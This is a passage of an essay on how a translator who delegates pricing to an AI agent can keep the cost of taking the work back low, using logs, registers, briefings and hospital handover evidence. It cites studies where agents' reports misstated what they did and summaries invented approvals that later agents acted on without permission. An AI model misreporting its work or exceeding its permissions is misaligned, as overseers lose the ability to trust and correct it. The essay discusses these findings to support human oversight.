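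## Ways to keep the reversal cost low

The surest way for the translator to avoid falling behind would be to learn everything the agent learns as it happens. In the invented model from the previous section, this would take 3 hours a month, or $120 of the translator's time. Over three years that would total $4,320, more than twice the $2,003 it would cost to catch up at the end, because much of what the translator learned along the way would be out of date by then. It would also use up time the translator meant to save by delegating pricing.

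Cheaper measures still have to fit a tight budget. If one halves the reversal cost, it saves the translator about $1,000 if they take pricing back after three years. At a 30 percent chance of their doing so, the expected saving is $300, or about $8 a month. The lower cost also lets the translator leave a moderately bad agent sooner, which adds roughly $2 a month. The measure is therefore worth about $10 a month, or 15 minutes of the translator's time.

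The budget is bigger if the translator might have to return in a hurry, for example because the provider closes the service. Clients won't wait while the translator does 50 hours of reading. The budget is also bigger for measures that prevent mistakes while the agent is still doing the work.

### A log of decisions and reasons

The agent could log each departure from the standard rate, with the price, the reason, what would end the arrangement, and a link to the email. The law firm's entry might read "12 cents for three jobs after the late delivery in March, then 14". Such a log makes past prices quicker to explain and preserves reasons that the provider might later delete. It does little to help the translator decide what a loyal client's goodwill is worth. Writing the log takes none of the translator's time. At five exceptions a month, it would have 180 entries after three years, which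 would take an hour and a half to read at half a minute each.

Short records help a successor, at least when the successor is another agent. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 programming tasks and had other agents finish the work. Successors that got notes as well as the files needed 20 to 46 percent fewer steps than those that got only the files. Those that got the full record of the first agent's actions needed 57 to 59 percent fewer. The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. A person might well prefer the notes, because they added fewer than 3,000 characters to the successor's initial reading, while the full record added about 80,000, which would take a person nearly an hour to read.

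People find full records slow to use. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), a display for following an agent's work, eight participants took an average of 145 seconds to answer a question about a single run using an existing dashboard, and 90 seconds using the new display. *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers interpret long agent runs, notes that a step-by-step log makes it hard to compare distant entries or find options the agent tried and dropped. A better layout can help people remember what happened. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who reviewed the finished task as a workflow recalled 94 percent of the agent's main steps, significantly more than people who reviewed it as a chat.

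People who can see an agent's steps can still miss its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each. In one task, participants used an agent to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. A redesigned display later helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The translator could likewise accept a bad price because the reasons logged for it look plausible.

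The agent may also leave out what matters. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their actions in thousands of real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of the missing actions were presumably trivial, such as opening a file. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done. If the translator's agent meant to hold the law firm at 14 cents and then gave way, its summary might not make that clear. It would be safer for ordinary software to build the log from the quotes actually sent and for the agent to add only the reasons.

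### A register of open promises

A register lists everything the agent has offered or accepted that is not yet settled, with the terms, an end date and a link to the message. The translator then doesn't have to search the mailbox for these items. Checking ten open promises might take five minutes a month. This is probably the most useful measure for the time it takes, because it also protects the translator from breaking a promise to a client such as the publisher.

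The main danger is a wrong entry that everyone trusts. Such errors can come from the summaries that long-running agents use to replace their older history. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked such summaries against a separate record of what the agent was allowed to do, using invented record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks. Two small open-weight models wrote the summaries. One model stated a restriction that the record didn't support in 1.2 percent of its summaries and an approval that didn't exist in 0.1 percent. For the other model, the figures were 2.4 and 1.3 percent. In one case, a manager had withdrawn his approval, but the summary described it as conditional.

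An agent that summarised its work every working day for three years would write about 750 summaries, and at Chu's rates, between one and ten of them would contain a false approval. Commercial agents may do better than these small models, but the rates are minimums, because Chu's readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged. The errors seemed to affect later work. When Chu replaced the false approvals with neutral text, the next agent acted without permission in 7 of 120 runs instead of 24, though a later set of runs showed a smaller drop.

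Entries can also be incomplete. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had coding agents that got stuck write tickets asking a person for help. The tickets almost always named the problem, but 35.7 percent only partly described what the agent had already done and checked. A register might similarly list the publisher's next book as "awaiting reply" without mentioning the ten percent.

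The best check is for the agent to confirm each promise with the client in writing when making it. That would also settle whether 60,000 words counts as a long book. But a register won't include expectations nobody has stated, such as the law firm's idea of a good price.

### Briefings, and the evidence from hospitals

A regular briefing might help the translator remember the accounts, which a file doesn't do. Once a month, the agent could spend fifteen minutes briefing the translator on the accounts that had changed, which would use up the whole budget.

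Most of the evidence on structured handovers comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift. In the best-known method, I-PASS, doctors cover the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, the actions still to take, and what to do if things change. The receiving doctor then repeats the main points back. Amy Starmer led the main study, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), at nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. It covered 10,740 admissions and compared the six months before the programmes introduced I-PASS with six months afterwards. Junior doctors had a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback.

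| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent, while handovers took no longer. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. But the study had no control group, the nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in, and errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine sites.

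*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023), a later study at 32 hospitals, found that junior doctors reported 47 percent fewer cases of harm from poor handovers. The hospitals had 18 months of outside coaching, and the doctors who reported the harm knew about the programme. Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that provides I-PASS training, though statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data.

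Other results are mixed. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that written handovers were still better after 18 months, but readmissions hadn't changed significantly. Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues (2024), in *Physician inpatient handoffs*, reviewed 42 studies of various handover methods. Harm to patients fell significantly in three of the 16 studies that measured it, and errors fell significantly in three of the seven that measured them.

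The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Making Healthcare Safer IV* concludes with moderate confidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. It also reports that almost all the favourable evidence comes from the developers, and that the only two randomised trials found no significant effect on patients. Those trials measured outcomes such as deaths and length of stay, which may not be sensitive enough to detect better handovers. No study in the review reported what a programme costs to run.

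A handover form alone may not do much. In a German trial described by the agency, doctors in seven intensive care wards got a handover checklist on a tablet with only brief instructions. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions didn't change significantly. Allen-Dicker and colleagues found that studies combining a new structure with training reported improvements more often.

Even the good results come from an easier case than the translator's. The incoming doctor has the same training as the outgoing one, works on the same ward and receives handovers all the time. Patients in the 2014 study stayed about five days on average, so there was little history to pass on. The agency's review left out transfers between wards, which involve a new team. After three years away, the translator has had no practice at receiving a handover and, like the companies that Ejodame and Oshri studied, may not know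 what to ask. The translator would probably need longer than the hospitals' pace, which works out to just over eight hours for 200 clients, because that pace suits a listener who needs to know only what has changed since the last shift. The best argument for monthly briefings is that they replace one very hard handover with many easy ones.

A briefing can fail if the translator listens and then forgets, or if the agent never raises the account that matters. Repeating the main points back helps with forgetting. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose also testing whether the receiver can apply the information and say what is still unclear. For example, the translator could say what to charge the law firm if it halved its orders, then compare the answer with the log. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested this on anyone, and they warn that a good answer doesn't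 prove full understanding. They also describe customer-service products that pass a conversation's history or a summary from an AI agent to a human colleague, with no documented check that the colleague has understood it.

### Deciding some cases personally

The translator could also set a few prices without the agent. This is the most direct way to keep practicing how to weigh one client against another, and a log can't provide that practice. If the agent sends 60 quotes a month, pricing one in twenty without it, at 20 minutes each, would take an hour, four times the 15-minute budget. Pricing one quote a month would exceed the budget by only five minutes.

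*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) offers some support. Sixteen people used an ordinary spreadsheet agent and one that let them inspect and change each step as it happened. Taking part affected how well they understood the task, and they caught errors that a later review would have missed. The paper concludes that people need to participate in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards can't replace this. That seems too demanding for pricing, because a translator who took part in every quote would be delegating very little.

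The cases should be drawn at random from long-standing clients. If the agent picked them, the translator would see the quotes it finds difficult but not the habits it has formed with everyone else, while a translator would probably pick mostly pleasant clients. The translator should also name a price before looking at the agent's, because otherwise they would just be approving its quotes.

### Mandates that expire

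The translator could make the agent's permission to offer discounts expire after a year. The agent would then have to quote standard rates until the translator renewed the permission. The discounts themselves could also end after a year unless both sides renewed them. In the model, this makes context go stale faster, so fewer old arrangements are left to explain. The translator would also have to consider whether to keep the agent at each expiry date, even if nothing had gone wrong.

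The main argument for such a date is that people tend to let existing arrangements continue without one. The employees in Handel's study of health insurance lost money by keeping their old plans, and an agent's permissions work the same way if they continue until someone objects.

Renewing takes only a few minutes a year, so the translator may click "renew" without thinking. Programmers who use Claude Code tend to approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience, and the translator could likewise come to review renewals less carefully. A mandate might also lapse during the translator's holiday, and the law firm would suddenly get a quote at 14 cents. Spreading the expiry dates over the year and having the agent give a month's warning would help, though adding reminders makes the translator more likely to ignore them.

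### Trial returns

For one week a year, the translator could handle pricing without the agent. This would show more directly than any of the other measures what taking pricing back would involve. If the translator has to look up the same kind of fact for every quote, the log needs a field for it. Doing so would also refresh the translator's knowledge of the clients who happen to write that week.

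At 40 minutes each, the week's 15 enquiries would take 10 hours and cost $400. That is about $33 a month, far above the budget. Some quotes would probably also be worse or later than the agent's.

Zhu and colleagues describe a cheaper alternative, in which people practise on recorded work while the real work continues. The translator could take ten of last month's enquiries, price them without seeing what the agent charged, and then compare the prices. Two hours of this once a year would cost about $7 a month and put no client at risk, but it wouldn't show how clients react to the translator's prices. Zhu and colleagues also warn that more urgent work can postpone this kind of practice indefinitely.

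A trial can make returning look easier than it is. The translator may have little work in August and may keep asking the agent questions, which they couldn't do if the provider had shut it down. Working without the agent for the first two days would give a more accurate result, even if the translator then needed it for the rest of the week.

### Privacy and the provider's interests

Better records are more useful to a thief. The translator's mailbox already contains most of the facts, but an intruder would have to search for them. A complete log would list every client's rate, which clients tolerate late delivery, and the lowest rate the translator will accept. A similar record of someone's family life or health could do far more damage if stolen.

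The translator can reduce the risk by deleting entries once a promise is settled or a special price has ended. Little is lost, because a successor needs expired context least. It also makes sense to record conclusions without copying the emails behind them, and to leave out clients who pay the standard rate.

Providers have little reason to offer any of this, since customers who can easily take work back are harder to keep, though they might use an easy exit to attract cautious new customers. The translator doesn't have to wait for them, because an agent that can edit documents can keep the log and the register in a spreadsheet stored outside the provider's service. Zinner points out that companies reward few employees for preparing an exit before anything has gone wrong.

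### When upkeep isn't worth it

For many small decisions, it is best not to preserve the context. Suppose the agent has ordered the translator's office supplies from a dozen shops over three years, and nobody remembers why it chose each one. Working out the reasons could take days, but the translator would never need them, because any shop sells printer paper. Zinner doesn't recommend recording everything either, and accepts that leaving context with a supplier may be fine when little depends on it.

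The translator can roughly judge whether upkeep is worthwhile by imagining that the agent disappeared tonight and they had to start again tomorrow with no history. Upkeep is a waste of time if the results would be almost as good, but some is worthwhile if someone would be owed something the translator didn't know about, or if one uninformed decision could do expensive damage. How much depends on how likely the translator is to want to make the decision themselves again. Someone who hates setting prices and plans to retire next year needs the register and perhaps nothing else.

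By this test, most of the translator's 200 clients need no attention, because a new quote at the standard rate would be good enough. Perhaps twenty have special arrangements or send enough work to matter, and the translator could go over two or three of them each month in fifteen minutes. The translator should also apply the test to groups of decisions. Forgetting why one client gets a small discount is harmless, but if forty clients have one, the translator may no longer know what the standard rate is.
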